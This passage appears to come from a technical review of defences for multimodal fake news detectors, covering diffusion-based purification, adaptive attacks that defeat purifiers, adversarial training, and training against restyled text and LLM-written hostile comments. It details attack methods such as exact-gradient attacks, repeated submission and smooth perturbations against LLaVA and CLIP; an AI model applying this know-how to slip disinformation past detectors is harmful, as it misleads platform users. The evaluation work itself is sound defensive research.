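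The reasoning is that an adversarial perturbation is fragile. While it still affects the encoder, a little extra noise changes the output a lot, so once extra noise barely changes the output, the perturbation has probably lost its effect. Fu and colleagues chose the threshold by adding noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarity scores of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. They also prove that, with enough noise, the classifier's most likely answer returns to the original label, provided the classifier is right often enough on noisy versions of the clean image. The proof covers the noisy image but not the denoising that follows.

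DiffCAP takes about 1.1 seconds per image, half as long as DiffPure. Fu and colleagues tested it on describing photographs, answering questions about them and sorting them into categories. They did not test a fake news detector, but the sorting task used CLIP, whose image encoder many newer detectors also use. The table gives results under attacks of four grey levels by attackers who did not know about the defence. Captioning results are CIDEr scores, which measure agreement with human-written captions, and the other rows give accuracy in per cent.

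| Task | Clean | Attacked | With DiffPure | With DiffCAP | DiffCAP's recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, LLaVA on COCO | 115.5 | 3.1 | 105.0 | 116.9 | 101% |
| General questions, LLaVA on VQAv2 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 66.0 | 68.5 | 92% |
| Questions about text, LLaVA on TextVQA | 37.1 | 0.0 | 22.2 | 28.9 | 78% |
| Categories, CLIP on ImageNet-R | 87.9 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 92% |

DiffCAP's recoveries are large and hold up as the attack grows. In the caption task, it still scored 109.7 against an attack of sixteen grey levels. The score with a trainable JPEG layer fell from 106.4 at two grey levels to 77.2 at four and 5.0 at sixteen.

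MultiDAP, from *Two Modalities Are Better Than One* (2026), uses a diffusion model that accepts text as well as images. It first learns a prompt from clean pictures, made of numbers instead of words, that describes what the pictures have in common without naming any category. MultiDAP then uses the prompt to adjust an attacked image, in only 5 to 20 steps, so that the diffusion model can more accurately predict noise added to it, a sign that the image resembles the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, MultiDAP matched the robustness of the best earlier purifiers more efficiently.

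All three are image classification datasets, so "multimodal" describes the diffusion model, not the classifier it protects. If the purifier used a news post's caption as its prompt, it could redraw the photograph to agree with the caption, which may be the false part of a fake post.

### Attacking through the purifier

To run an adaptive attack on a purifier, the attacker needs to know how a change in the uploaded image affects the classifier's error after noising and denoising. The attacker can calculate this gradient directly by working back through every denoising step. But a purifier may take dozens or hundreds of steps, and storing all the intermediate calculations takes more memory than most researchers have, so many early tests approximated the gradient instead.

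Lee and Kim showed that approximating a purifier's gradient in an attack can make the defence look much stronger than it is. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten categories, and with an attack budget of eight grey levels, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45% when the attack used a common approximation of the gradient. It fell to 46.84% when the attack followed the gradient through a shortened version of the denoising process. The same change lowered accuracy for another purifier, GDMP, from 75.59% to 24.06%.

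*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) presented a related attack that saves memory by working through the denoising chain one segment at a time. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) stores only the image at each denoising step and recomputes everything else when needed, which makes exact gradients feasible. Under the MEFA attack, a DiffPure-type purifier had 42.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 70.64% that the DiffPure paper reported under its own attack. A purifier built on another common kind of diffusion model had 35.29% accuracy.

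These purifiers still help, keeping accuracy at 35% to 43% when an undefended classifier often falls to zero at this budget. But the randomness that makes them hard to attack also gives the attacker more chances. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that testing each attacked image once underestimates the risk, because an attacker can submit it again. If a fake post gets past the purifier and detector 20% of the time, and each attempt is independent, uploading the same picture five times gives it a 67% chance of getting through at least once.

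Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argue in *DiffBreak* (2025) that a gradient attack on such a system mainly steers the diffusion model, so that the purifier itself produces an adversarial image. They conclude that the defence collapses once a test accounts for randomness and repeated submission. They also designed an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes, limited by how similar the image looks to a person rather than by a fixed number of grey levels. Denoisers have trouble removing these changes because real photographs also contain smooth variation. In *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the new purifier proposed in that paper did better.

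### Purifiers for models that read text and images

All of those adaptive tests were on image classifiers. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, June 2026) surveyed 50 papers on diffusion models in attacks and defences. It found four diffusion-based defences for text or multi-modal models, and no published attack on any of them that followed the gradient through the purifier. Three of them protect text classifiers. The fourth, *CoDefend* (2025), combines an image purifier with a learned prefix for the text prompt, and was tested on captions and questions about images.

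The survey does not list DiffCAP, which has the same gap. Fu and colleagues ran an adaptive test at eight grey levels on 100 images per dataset, and LLaVA's caption score with DiffCAP fell only from 122.2 on clean images to 114.9. However, their attack computed gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, and Lee and Kim's results give good reason to doubt a test that relies on an approximate gradient.

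Lin and colleagues filled part of the gap in November 2026. They put several purifiers in front of their shopping agent and computed exact gradients through each one. The agent was right on about 93% of unaltered pages. One purifier, "Divide-and-Conquer" in the table, adds more noise to the areas the model attends to most, and they cut its denoising steps from 200 to four.

| Defence | Accuracy, static attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack | Pages |
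|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 60 |
| Random noise without denoising | 39.6% | 12.1% | 60 |
| DiffCAP | 25.0% | 10.0% | 20 |
| Diffusion with one fixed noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% | 60 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 87.5% | 57.5% | 60 |
| The same with more noise elsewhere in the image | 89.2% | 80.8% | 60 |

DiffCAP performed poorly even against the static attack. Its figures from 20 pages are rough, but its accuracy under static attack on the full 60 pages was still only 30.0%. Part of the reason must be the budget of 64 grey levels, four times the largest that Fu and colleagues tried. At eight levels, on the photographs with text, DiffCAP gave 60.6% accuracy under static attack, compared with 22.8% with no defence and 87.6% with the four-step Divide-and-Conquer purifier. Lin and colleagues tried five versions of DiffCAP's stopping rule on the shopping pages,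 and none exceeded 35.0%. Another purifier, which estimates from the image how much noise to add, gave accuracy 18.3 points lower than a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount. Smooth perturbations look like ordinary picture content, so this purifier added hardly more noise to attacked photographs than to clean ones.

The last row of the table is the most encouraging result for purification so far, though that purifier loses 5.3 points on unaltered pages. The result may not hold against a stronger attack. When Lin and colleagues tripled the length of the attack and restarted it on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 15 points with the fixed noise level and by 2.5 with the four-step purifier, but they did not repeat this check for the version with more noise. A shopping agent also only has to recognise a product, which it can still do after some redrawing,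 whereas a fake news detector may have to notice that a picture has been doctored. The extra noise that makes the last purifier stronger is likely to make that harder.

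## How much robustness does adversarial training add?

Purification takes time on every photograph a platform receives, whereas adversarial training is done before the detector is used. Developers attack their own detector during training and teach it the correct label for each attacked post. This can restore nearly all the accuracy lost to the attack used in training. There is less evidence about other attacks, and much of it comes from models built for tasks other than detecting fake news.

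### One training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the error J low on the training posts. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low on the worst version of each post that an attacker could produce:

min_θ E[ max J(θ; I + δ_I, T + δ_T, y) ], with ‖δ_I‖ ≤ ε_I and ‖δ_T‖ ≤ ε_T.

I and T are a post's image and text, y is its correct label, and E is the average over the training posts. The maximum runs over all changes δ_I to the image and δ_T to the text that stay within their budgets, ε_I and ε_T. The budgets are separate because their units differ. ε_I limits the change to each pixel value, while ε_T usually limits the change to the embeddings, the numbers that represent words inside the detector.

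Suppose the crocodile post comes up in training, and the detector gives it a probability of 0.83 of being fake. PGD alters the photograph and the embeddings to raise the error while the weights stay fixed. The probability of "fake" falls to 0.20. The error, usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, rises from 0.19 to 1.61. Training then keeps the altered post fixed, leaves its label as "fake", and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. The old alterations may no longer work the next time this post comes up, so PGD computes new ones.

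### What it costs

Each PGD step takes a full forward and backward pass through the detector, and updating the weights takes one more. Training on a post with ten PGD steps therefore takes about 11 times the usual computation. If only one post in five is adversarial, training takes about three times the usual computation overall, because five posts require 4 + 11 = 15 passes instead of 5.

Fast adversarial training replaces PGD with a single FGSM step, so it needs only twice the computation of standard training. It risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the model resists single-step attacks but remains vulnerable to multi-step ones. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* lists several remedies, such as starting from a random perturbation or from the one computed in the previous round of training.

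Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images too. A detector that must give the same answer for every picture within four grey levels of the original has to ignore any evidence that faint, even when it would help. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured this loss on LLaVA, the vision-language model used in the DiffCAP tests, by replacing its CLIP image encoder with FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 75.5% to 67.1% for general questions, and from 42.9% to 31.0% for questions about text in the picture. As with purification, the loss was greatest for small details.

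### Why protection follows the training attack

The maximum in the objective covers only changes within the chosen budgets. A detector trained on image changes of up to four grey levels has never trained on changes of eight levels, or on altered words. The cartoon pictures that misled BDANN are far outside any such budget. Training also uses only the worst change that the training attack finds. If PGD stops early, a stronger attack may find a worse change within the same budget.

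Adversarial training can help against attacks that weren't used in training, since an encoder that reacts less to one small change may react less to others. But the training objective doesn't guarantee this, so only tests against different attacks can show whether it happens.

### Early tests on fake news detectors

Chen and colleagues used adversarial training to defend the text side of their five detectors. They ran FGSM with ε = 0.1 on the text embeddings of Twitter posts, and paired the 1,000 resulting texts with their unaltered images and correct labels. They then trained the detectors on both these and ordinary posts for 20 epochs.

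Adversarial training made EANN and MVAE, the two detectors that were sensitive to text attacks, more robust. The other three had little to gain because text attacks had barely affected them. Chen and colleagues did not try adversarial training on images, where attacks had done much more damage.

They add that it is hard to defend against such attacks without knowing about them beforehand. FGSM on embeddings is also an unusual attack to prepare for, because the altered embeddings may not correspond to any real caption. Training on reworded posts or comments avoids this problem.

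*Multi-modal False Information Detection Based on Adversarial Learning* (2022) applied adversarial training to both text and images. Its detector, MFAT, combines a pre-trained multi-modal model with attention between text and image, and is trained against attacks on the resulting features. This training made the detector less vulnerable to three types of multi-modal attack in experiments on two datasets. MFAT is an early example of training on perturbed features, a choice that makes later results hard to interpret.

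### MADSL

The largest reported gain on a fake news detector comes from *Fake news detection with GAN-augmented contrastive learning and multimodal attention* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its detector, MADSL, has the same kinds of encoder as EANN, including VGG-19 for images, and a similar event classifier. It adds several attention layers that use the text to weight each region of the image. It also uses contrastive learning, which moves the features of posts with the same label closer together and those of real and fake posts further apart.

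One in five training samples is adversarial. PGD generates these samples in 10 steps of size 1/255, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

On Weibo, MADSL's accuracy fell 1.1 points under attack, from 85.3% on unaltered posts to 84.2%. A version trained without adversarial samples scored 46.3% under attack. If that version was as accurate as MADSL on unaltered posts, adversarial training restored 97% of the accuracy it lost to the attack.

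The test set has 884 fake posts and 524 real ones, so calling every post fake would give 63% accuracy. The detector trained without adversarial samples did much worse. Only 30.5% of the posts it labelled real were real. Together with the class counts, this implies that the attack got roughly half the fake posts labelled real and nearly two thirds of the real posts labelled fake.

Wu and colleagues' figures for MADSL are slightly inconsistent. Its precision and recall imply accuracies of about 83.8% before the attack and 82.7% after it, although the drop is still 1.1 points. On Twitter, MADSL's clean accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 69% for calling every tweet fake, so an attack had much less detection ability to remove there.

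### Did the attack change pixels or features?

Wu and colleagues don't make clear whether their attack changes pixels or features inside the detector. Their formula keeps each perturbed sample close to the "original input", they call the test perturbations imperceptible to humans, and they give the perturbation budget in 255ths, all of which suggest pixels. But they also write that during training they sampled "multimodal features" and applied PGD to the adversarial share of them. Those features are numbers that the detector computes after a post has gone through the encoders.

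The results don't settle whether the attack changed the image's pixels or the detector's internal features. VGG-19's weights stay fixed while MADSL trains, so adversarial training cannot make the image encoder more resistant. In Chen and colleagues' test, pixel changes of about 2.5 grey levels did nearly all the damage to detectors with the same encoder. Losing only 1.1 points at four levels would therefore be remarkable when only the layers after the encoder were retrained. On the other hand, 4/255 is only about 0.016. A change that small to internal features seems unlikely to make an undefended detector lose almost 40 points, unless the feature values are themselves very small.

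If the attack changed pixels, the test resembles something a poster could do to a photograph, though it leaves out attacks on the caption. If it changed features, no poster could carry it out directly, because a poster controls only the pixels and words, and the encoders compute the features from these. Altering a photograph by four grey levels could move some features by much more than 4/255, and these changes would then exceed any used in the detector's training.

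Training and testing also used the same number of attack steps, step size and budget. Wu and colleagues do not specify whether they recomputed the test perturbations against the retrained detector. The 1.1-point drop is therefore good evidence that MADSL resists the attack it trained on, but little evidence of how it handles larger budgets, longer attacks or changed words.

### Measuring which modality is weaker

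VARMAT, the method in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, also works on features, and does so openly. It starts from the observation that equal attacks on different modalities do unequal damage. Let x_m be the features of modality m, and let the attacker change them by up to a fraction λ of their overall size, ‖x_m‖. A single gradient step then raises the error by roughly λ times

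v_m = ‖∇J_m‖ · ‖x_m‖,

where ∇J_m is the gradient of the error with respect to those features. VARMAT uses v_m as its measure of vulnerability, and one ordinary forward and backward pass is enough to compute it.

For example, suppose a post's image features have size 10 and gradient 0.3, and its text features have size 5 and gradient 0.1. The image's vulnerability is then 3 and the text's is 0.5, so the image accounts for 86% of the total. An attacker with a limited overall budget should use most of it on the image. The VARMAT study built attacks that divide the budget this way, and they usually did more damage than equal splits.

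During training, VARMAT adds a penalty to the error on the perturbed sample:

penalty = β · Σ ‖∇J_m‖.

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, which is 0.4β in the example. The image contributes three quarters of the penalty, so training can reduce it most by making the detector less sensitive to small changes in the image features.

VARMAT's experiments used no fake news data. CMU-MOSEI is a dataset for recognising sentiment, and UR-FUNNY is one for recognising humour, both from video, speech and text. AVMNIST combines pictures of digits with recordings of spoken digits. The table shows the case with the largest gain on each dataset, at λ = 0.5. Each figure is the percentage of samples that the model classified correctly both before and after the attack.

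| Dataset | No defence | Fast adversarial training | With VARMAT's penalty | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI | 0.00 | 55.76 | 68.49 | 12.73 |
| UR-FUNNY | 3.78 | 35.82 | 58.03 | 22.21 |
| AVMNIST | 0.74 | 1.55 | 12.74 | 11.19 |

These are the largest gains across combinations of four fast training methods and several attacks. On AVMNIST, the model still failed on 87% of the samples, and its clean accuracy fell from 67.7% to 62.2%. On CMU-MOSEI, ordinary fast adversarial training produced most of the gain and VARMAT added to it, with no loss of clean accuracy in this case.

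One strength of the study is that it trained with λ = 0.01 but tested with 0.2 and 0.5. The protection therefore extended to much larger changes than those used in training, though the changes were still to the same features.

On CMU-MOSEI, where video was the most vulnerable modality, training only against attacks on video gave less robustness than training against attacks on all modalities with three of the four training methods. For the older fake news detectors, the most vulnerable modality would usually be images. If training covers only that modality, an attacker who can change all of them can still exploit the others.

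### Robust features do not guarantee robust inputs

The formula for v_m includes both the size of the features and the gradient, so a defence could penalise both. VARMAT leaves size out because a model could lower that penalty just by shrinking its features towards zero. Under the attack on features, whose budget depends on their size, such a model would look robust without learning anything useful.

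The study tested this alternative on CMU-MOSEI. With one fast training method, the model with the size penalty classified 75.8% of samples correctly when PGD attacked the features, compared with 68.5% for VARMAT. When PGD attacked the inputs, the model with the size penalty classified 7.2% correctly and VARMAT 9.6%. With the other three training methods, VARMAT classified between 39% and 54% correctly under the input attack, and the model with the size penalty between 3% and 30%.

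The input attack was harsh because it could push inputs beyond the range of real values. Even so, robustness to changed features was a poor predictor of robustness to changed inputs, and ranking two defences by it could put them in the wrong order. It therefore matters whether Wu and colleagues attacked MADSL by changing pixels or features.

### Attacking a screenshot and its text together

*PP3D* (King, Ozen and colleagues, 2025) tests its detector with changes to both image and text. The detector identifies scam web pages, such as fake virus warnings and fraudulent offers of technical support. One encoder processes a screenshot, and another processes the text that character-recognition software extracts from it. The detector then fuses the encoders' outputs much as EANN does.

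King and colleagues ran PGD on the screenshots with full access to the image encoder. They had the language model GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the extracted text at five levels of severity, from small typing errors to heavy distortion of spelling and meaning. With each increase in severity, they also allowed PGD to make larger changes to the image. They measured the share of scam pages detected when the detector raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless pages.

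| Text level | Image budget in grey levels | Detected before adversarial training | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 96.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 81.6% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 8 | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 16 | 56.4% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 4.0% | 99.4% |

Detection recovered almost completely at the highest attack level and did not get worse on unaltered scam pages. But the training data contained the same five attack levels as the test. Each epoch used 10,000 unaltered pages and 2,000 attacked pages from each level, so half the training pages were adversarial.

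The high scores may also be partly due to the detector learning to treat the noise itself as a sign of a scam. This could have happened if most of the attacked training pages were scams, but King and colleagues do not specify how many were harmless. It would explain why the detector caught slightly more pages at 32 grey levels than at 16. The same flaw would be dangerous in a fake news detector, because anyone could get a genuine post flagged by adding noise to a copy of its photograph. Attacking harmless pages and counting the false alarms would test for this.

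A real attacker would also have to change the text through the web page. King and colleagues instead altered the extracted words directly, to imitate character recognition errors that an attacker might cause. Their test therefore shows how the detector handles badly distorted text, but not how easily an attacker could produce that text.

### Starting from a robust encoder

Developers can build a detector around an image encoder that has already gone through adversarial training, instead of retraining the whole detector. Malik and colleagues compared this approach with adversarial training of LLaVA itself.

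They altered LLaVA's training images with three steps of PGD at a budget of four grey levels. This training changed the language model and the layer that connects it to the image encoder, but not the encoder itself. The table gives average scores for describing photographs (CIDEr) and answering questions about them (accuracy in per cent), before and after a strong attack of eight grey levels.

| Image encoder | Adversarial training of LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
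|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| CLIP | Yes | 54.8 | 0.0 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | No | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | No | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Yes | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Adversarial training on top of ordinary CLIP nearly halved LLaVA's caption score on clean images and gave no protection against attack. This is probably because an attack on CLIP distorts the image features so badly that the later layers get little usable information. MADSL also keeps an ordinary image encoder fixed and trains the layers behind it. It could still succeed where LLaVA failed, since classifying posts as real or fake is simpler than writing captions, but the comparison is another reason to doubt that MADSL's small drop came from an attack on pixels.

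AdvXLCLIP-L added the most robustness. It was adversarially trained on a very large collection of images and captions from the web. Its features could differ from CLIP's, while FARE's had to stay close to them so that FARE could replace CLIP in existing models. Another encoder in the study, adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, scored only 7.3 on captions under attack. Both the scale of the training and the use of captions seem to matter.

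Once LLaVA had a robust encoder, adversarial training of the other parts raised scores under attack by 1.9 points on captions and 4.3 on questions, but lowered scores on clean images by 4.0 and 2.5 points respectively. Also retraining the encoder at this stage reduced the attacked caption score from 43.5 to 35.1. Training with five PGD steps gave slightly worse results than training with three.

These encoders were trained at four grey levels, so the test at eight allowed larger changes than training did. Malik and colleagues also tried two other kinds of attack on the version with both forms of adversarial training and found similar robustness. The strength of the attack still mattered heavily. With AdvXLCLIP-L alone, the caption score was 64.1 under a single attack aimed at one correct caption. The stronger attack in the table used several correct captions and made further attempts on the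 images that survived, lowering the score to 41.6 at the same budget.

For fake news detectors built on CLIP, replacing the encoder looks more promising than retraining only the layers behind it. *CivicBench* supports this, since the video detectors that held up best in its tests had encoders trained on attacked images. A developer would still need to check that the new encoder preserves signs of doctoring. The loss of detail may be modest, since AdvXLCLIP-L answered questions about text in photographs with 39.0% accuracy on unattacked images, compared with 42.9% for CLIP and 31.0% for FARE.

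### Training for missing inputs is a different defence

Some work on fake news detection uses the word "robust" for detectors that cope with incomplete posts. *Towards Robust and Realible Multimodal Misinformation Recognition with Incomplete Modality* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector, MMLNet, on posts with randomly deleted words and hidden squares of the image. MMLNet uses separate classifiers for the text, the image and the two together, and learns how much weight to give each. On Weibo, its accuracy was 95.2% on complete posts and 91.6% with half the words and half the image missing. The best competing detector fell from 92.5% to 84.4%. Training and testing used the same pattern of missing parts.

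MMLNet's training is useful when posts lose material as people copy and share them, but it doesn't prepare a detector for an attacker. It lowers the average error over random gaps, while adversarial training lowers the error on the worst change. Suppose an attacker may delete five words from a 20-word caption, which gives 15,504 possible deletions. If only one of them makes the detector call a fake post real, random deletion will almost never produce it, but an attacker who can search through them all will find it.

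Most attacks don't delete anything. FGSM, for example, alters a photograph but leaves every part of the picture in place, so learning to rely on whatever remains of a post doesn't teach a detector to rely less on the altered photograph. Training with missing captions could even make the detector more vulnerable, by teaching it to rely more on the image when the text is incomplete. An attacker could then shorten the caption and perturb the photograph.

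## What protects detectors from reworded text and hostile comments?

Most of the evidence on reworded text and hostile comments comes from detectors that read only text, or a post together with the discussion beneath it. Some of it should apply to multi-modal detectors, because they also have a text encoder, and training can make that encoder less sensitive to wording however the detector handles the image. But text-only tests don't cover fusion, the way a detector combines text and image. If a detector uses CLIP to measure how well a caption fits its photograph, an attacker can search for the wording that fits best, and a defence that uses only the text can't guard against that.

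### Why text has no ε

A photograph still shows the same thing if no pixel value changes by more than two or three grey levels, so its label stays correct. Text has no comparable limit. Adding one word to the crocodile caption gives "No crocodile in the flooded metro this morning", which turns a false claim into a true one. "Croc spotted on submerged subway platform earlier today" makes the same claim as the original caption but shares no words with it. A defence needs a limit that allows the second rewrite and excludes the first, but a limit on the number of changed words would do the reverse.

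In adversarial training, the altered post keeps its old label. If the rewrite has changed the claim, that label is wrong and the detector learns the wrong answer. Tests also keep the old label, so they would count it as a successful attack when a detector correctly classifies the "no crocodile" caption as real.

Researchers therefore combine several looser limits. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) sorts them into four kinds: the new text should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, differ by few edits and not look suspicious. People asked whether two sentences are similar may say yes just because only a few words differ, so the paper recommends asking them directly whether the change preserves the meaning. Many attacks would fail that check, and *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) found that attacks on misinformation classifiers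 often left the text malformed or useless as misinformation. In many cases, though, one barely noticeable change was enough to fool the classifier.

Unlike rewording, planting comments leaves the post unchanged, so its label can't change, and the number of comments is a natural way to limit the attack's size. But the attacker can write anything in the comments, and researchers haven't agreed on how many to use in tests.

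### Training on rewritten articles

Language models can rewrite an article fluently while keeping its claims. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023) built a test by having a language model rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer. A detector that has learned to equate tabloid style with falsehood gets both kinds wrong. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) measured an accuracy of about 37% on restyled news for a Llama language model that had no training as a detector. Restyling also made such models give wrong verdicts with high confidence, so a platform can't rely on a model's confidence to decide which posts a person should check.

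*MANTIS* (2026) describes a defence that trains a text-only detector, built on Llama-3.1-8B, with six rewrites of every article. Two change the writing style (mainstream or tabloid), two change the emotion (neutral or stronger), and two present the story either as public information or as a bid for attention. At each training step, the detector computes its error J on all six and learns from the original and the worst rewrite:

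loss = λ · J(original) + (1 − λ) · max J(rewrite),

with λ between 0.71 and 0.75. This has the same structure as adversarial training on images, except that the maximum runs over six ready-made texts instead of every change within ε.

The rewriting model had instructions to preserve the claims, and two human judges found that it did so in 58 of 60 sampled rewrites. With a sample this small, the true share of rewrites that alter a claim could be as high as 11%.

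The table shows the percentage of correctly classified articles that at least one of three test rewrites pushed to the wrong label.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | PolitiFact (politics) | GossipCop (entertainment) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 34.9% |
| Original articles only | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Originals and a random rewrite | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Originals and the worst rewrite | 7.5% | 5.1% |

Ordinary training on unaltered articles produced most of the protection. On GossipCop, training on random rewrites added almost no protection, but training on the worst rewrite each time cut the remaining failures by nearly half. The differences on PolitiFact are less certain because its test set has only 90 articles, where two percentage points is about two articles.

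The nearest result for a multi-modal detector comes from Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos*. Their detector reads a video's text, frames and sound. A language model rewrites the text in neutral, formal and sensational styles, and the detector combines the encodings of all three versions with that of the original. Without the rewrites, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.5% on one dataset and from 85.0% to 80.9% on another. These were ordinary posts, so the figures show that rewriting helps such a detector in general, but not whether it protects against a hostile caption. It might, since the three rewrites could come out much the same whichever style the attacker chose.

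### Training on hostile comments

In *MALCOM*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) generated comments that made five text detectors give the label the attacker wanted about 94% of the time.

In *Group-Adaptive Adversarial Learning for Robust Fake News Detection Against Malicious Comments*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) developed a defence they now call CogniDir. It trains a detector on comments written by language models, sorted into three groups by how they mislead. Under the crocodile post, a comment that distorts facts might be "The guard counted three of them", one that uses bad logic might be "The metro is closed, so it must be true", and one that manipulates emotions might be "They're hiding this from us, keep your children away". The detector, which doesn't use images, encodes the article and each comment separately with BERT, joins the results and classifies them.

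CogniDir gives more training comments to the groups that the detector handles worst. In each round, it tests the detector on every group and computes a vulnerability score,

s = −a · log q − (1 − a) · log(1 − q),

where a is the detector's accuracy on that group and q is the probability it typically gives to the correct label (the geometric mean). A group's share of the training comments is then s + 1 divided by the sum of s + 1 over all three groups.

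Suppose accuracy is 90% on distorted facts, 80% on bad logic and 60% on emotional comments, with q at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The scores are then 0.36, 0.53 and 0.69, and the shares are 30%, 33% and 37%. The adjustment is mild because adding 1 to every score keeps the shares close to a third. A group with accuracy and q both at 0.1 gets the same score as one with both at 0.9, so a detector that was consistently wrong about a group would not get extra training on it. This probably didn't matter in practice, since an earlier version of the method started with accuracies of 59% to 82%.

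The next table gives results for CogniDir and for GenFEND, an existing detector that also uses comments. Weibo16 and Weibo20 are Chinese datasets, and RumourEval-19 is English. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for real and fake posts. The recovery share here uses macro-F1 instead of accuracy.

| Dataset | Detector | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, after training | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
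| Weibo16 | CogniDir | 0.954 | 0.789 | 0.943 | 93% |
| Weibo16 | GenFEND | 0.921 | 0.577 | 0.862 | 83% |
| Weibo20 | CogniDir | 0.934 | 0.729 | 0.947 | 106% |
| Weibo20 | GenFEND | 0.889 | 0.642 | 0.761 | 48% |
| RumourEval-19 | CogniDir | 0.823 | 0.549 | 0.810 | 95% |
| RumourEval-19 | GenFEND | 0.662 | 0.457 | 0.603 | 71% |

In the earlier version's main test, each post had six comments: one genuine, one from each of the three hostile groups, and two picked at random from all four kinds. Hostile comments therefore outnumbered genuine ones by three to one on average, which is plausible for a new post with few replies but not for a popular one. Before robust training, the attack made GenFEND change its answer on many posts it had classified correctly, labelling 36% to 55% of the real ones as fake and 32% to 50% of the fake ones as real.

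On Weibo20, CogniDir did slightly better under attack than on clean posts. The gap was larger in an earlier experiment on RumourEval-19, where it scored 0.924 under attack and 0.822 without. The language model Qwen2.5-32B had written the hostile comments for both training and testing, and Tong and colleagues suspect that the detector had partly learned to recognise that model's style. They switched to a mixture of three language models, which gave a more believable score of 0.81.

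A mixture may not remove the shortcut entirely. The instructions for writing a hostile comment include choosing a misleading direction, such as making a real story look fake, so the comments tend to argue against the true label. A detector that can spot them could then predict the opposite of what they argue. Adding comments in the same style that argue for the true label would test for this.

### Making every message count about equally

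*SINCon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defends detectors that judge a rumour by the discussion around it. These detectors represent the discussion as a tree, with the original post at the root and replies and reposts branching from it. A graph neural network passes information between connected messages and then summarises the whole tree. A message with many connections can strongly affect that summary, so an attacker gains most by replying to such a message.

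In the attack, GPT-3.5 writes messages that stay on topic but resemble the original post as little as possible. The attacker attaches up to 50 of them per discussion to the most influential message, stopping when the detector no longer classifies the post as a rumour. The average Twitter discussion in the dataset has 1,111 messages, so 50 is under 5%, but the smallest has only 10.

SINCon trains the detector on three versions of each discussion: one complete, one that hides the most influential 10% of messages, and one that hides the least influential 10%. Training makes the summaries of these versions similar to each other and different from those of other discussions. The detector then has to rely on many messages, so an attacker gains less by planting one in a good position. SINCon uses no hostile messages in training, so the detector can't learn the style of the model that writes them.

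The table shows accuracy when the attacker prepared the messages using the same kind of detector as the target. The Twitter and Weibo datasets here are collections of discussions, not the text-and-image datasets of the same names.

| Detector | Dataset | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with SINCon | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN | Twitter | 89.8% | 76.0% | 88.3% | 89% |
| BiGCN | Weibo | 91.4% | 64.6% | 87.0% | 84% |
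| GACL | Twitter | 87.5% | 53.5% | 82.5% | 85% |
| GACL | Weibo | 92.0% | 49.3% | 85.4% | 85% |
| GARD | Twitter | 89.2% | 68.5% | 77.1% | 41% |
| GARD | Weibo | 93.1% | 71.9% | 82.3% | 49% |

The attack targeted only rumours, which make up half of each dataset. If these accuracies cover the whole test set, GACL caught fewer than one rumour in ten on Weibo, where its accuracy was 49.3%. Across all 18 combinations, including those where the attacker prepared the attack on a different detector, SINCon raised accuracy under attack by 16.6 points on average and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4.

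Hiding messages at random also helped. It raised BiGCN's accuracy under attack on Weibo from 64.6% to 80.2%, 70% of SINCon's gain. But it reduced accuracy on ordinary posts to 84.3%, while SINCon kept it at 90.9%. Choosing which messages to hide therefore matters at least as much for ordinary posts as for attacked ones.

### Two results that are harder to interpret

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) present a method called ADAAT in *Rumor Detection with Adaptive Data Augmentation and Adversarial Training*. It also treats a rumour as a graph. During training, it randomly alters the less important connections and features, and uses adversarial training to create difficult internal representations for the detector to learn from. When the test data was attacked, accuracy on three rumour datasets fell by only 1.3% (Twitter15), 1.4% (Twitter16) and 1.2% (PHEME).

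The paper's abstract describes the data as "attacked" but doesn't name the attack. ADAAT's training changes graphs and representations, not sentences, so these figures don't show that it resists paraphrases or planted comments. The drops could also be small because the attack was weak.

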